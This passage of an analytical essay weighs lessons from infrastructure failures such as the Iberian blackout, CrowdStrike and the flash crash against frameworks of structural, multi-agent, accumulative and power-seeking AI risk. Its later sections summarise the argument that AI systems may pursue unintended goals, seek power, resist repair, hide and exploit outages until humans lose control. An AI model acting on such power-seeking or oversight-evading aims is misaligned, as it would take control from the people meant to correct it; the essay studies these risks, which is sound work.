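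Maas allowed two exceptions. One covers decisions that people carry out at their own pace, such as prison sentences, where there is time to notice an error. The other covers fields in which everyone involved wants safe operation, and he included critical infrastructure among them. The Iberian blackout suggests that the second exception is too broad. Everyone wanted the grid to stay up, but owners also had reason to protect their own equipment, and some power plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

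Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed a third category, "structural" risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people act. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. One of their examples is the railways of 1914. One view, which historians still dispute, is that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely, and so helped spread the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended.

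An Uber self-driving test car killed a person in 2018. Its computer detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also call a risk structural if changing one person's or company's behaviour would leave it almost unchanged. By this test, the data centres that left the grid in Virginia posed a structural risk, because many sites had the same counter and one cautious owner would have made little difference. The CrowdStrike failure was not structural, because almost none of the damage would have happened if the company had released its file in stages. The remedy for the data centres is therefore a common rule, and the remedy for CrowdStrike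 is better testing.

The labels can also affect who gets the blame. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though nobody in particular was at fault. His worry applies to Spain, where investigators found many interacting causes and each party has used the others' share to play down its own.

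Hammond and colleagues extend the structural view to interacting AI agents. Even if each agent faithfully serves its owner, agents can conflict when their owners' interests differ, and testing an agent alone will not reveal this. They recommend tests with many agents, pauses when the agents' behaviour crosses set limits, and possibly rules on when companies may update their models, so that the models do not all change at once.

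Some of its warnings are mathematical. A single program that learns by Q-learning, the method used in the simulated market of colluding traders, will settle on the best strategy under modest conditions, but several such programs together may keep adjusting to one another without settling. With more learning agents, chaotic behaviour, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, can become the norm. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in leading AI systems and described groups of advanced agents as rare. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that hundreds of agents can act together without orders, though they cooperated rather than behaving chaotically.

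In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that damage could also build up slowly. She contrasted the usual "decisive" scenario, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or disempowers humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, people riot and regional conflicts grow into wars.

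Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. The trigger in her scenario is also a deliberate attack, so the scenario doesn't show that an accident alone could have the same result.

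Her hypothesis allows for partial recoveries, as long as each crisis leaves society weaker. Most of the cases are evidence against this weakening. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced price limits. Germany changed its inverters, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare turned to staged releases. Botnets are the main exception, because they have grown far larger since Mirai despite new laws and arrests. However, much of her argument is about trust and political stability, which the cases do not measure.

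Other researchers think the larger danger is an AI system that acts against people on purpose. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) without relying on an extremely rapid rise in AI abilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises that people will be able to build highly capable AI systems, that some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend and will seek power to achieve them, and that humanity will permanently lose control as a result.

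This view better explains why the harm would last. When a grid fails by accident, nothing works against the repair crews, whereas a system that wanted to keep control would resist repair, hide, or strike again. The older cascades are little evidence for or against such a system, since relays have no goals. The two dangers can still combine, because a widespread outage might give a hostile system an opportunity or lead people to hand more control to machines to recover quickly.

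### What carries over to AI

These cases support a conclusion about AI when it depends only on features that AI certainly shares with the older systems. Copies of one model can fail together because they are identical. A cloud provider's outage stops every product that relies on it alone, with or without AI. An AI agent with permission to operate equipment can do damage before a person reacts, because a fixed program with the same permission already can. These three points are enough to show that AI in infrastructure is a systemic risk wherever many operators give copies of one model direct control or cannot operate without the same provider.

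Predictions about how AI agents will behave toward one another rest on analogy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the flash crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it. The paper acknowledges that these programs were algorithms, not AI agents, but suggests that agents would likely have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation or even set one off. That is a reasonable guess, but the crash provides no evidence for it. The experiments with language models found less herding than among people and more agreement in their errors, so agents may not fail the way traders do.

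The claim that a cascade of AI systems would cause permanent collapse is the weakest, because no past cascade has caused one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's account as a starting point but notes that applying it to a particular AI system requires describing the actual interactions. For a power grid, this means knowing which equipment the agents can operate, what signals they react to, and which other companies use the same model. Working this out takes a great deal of effort. After the Iberian blackout, 49 experts needed almost a year and 472 pages to explain about 90 seconds, even though the equipment they studied followed fixed settings.
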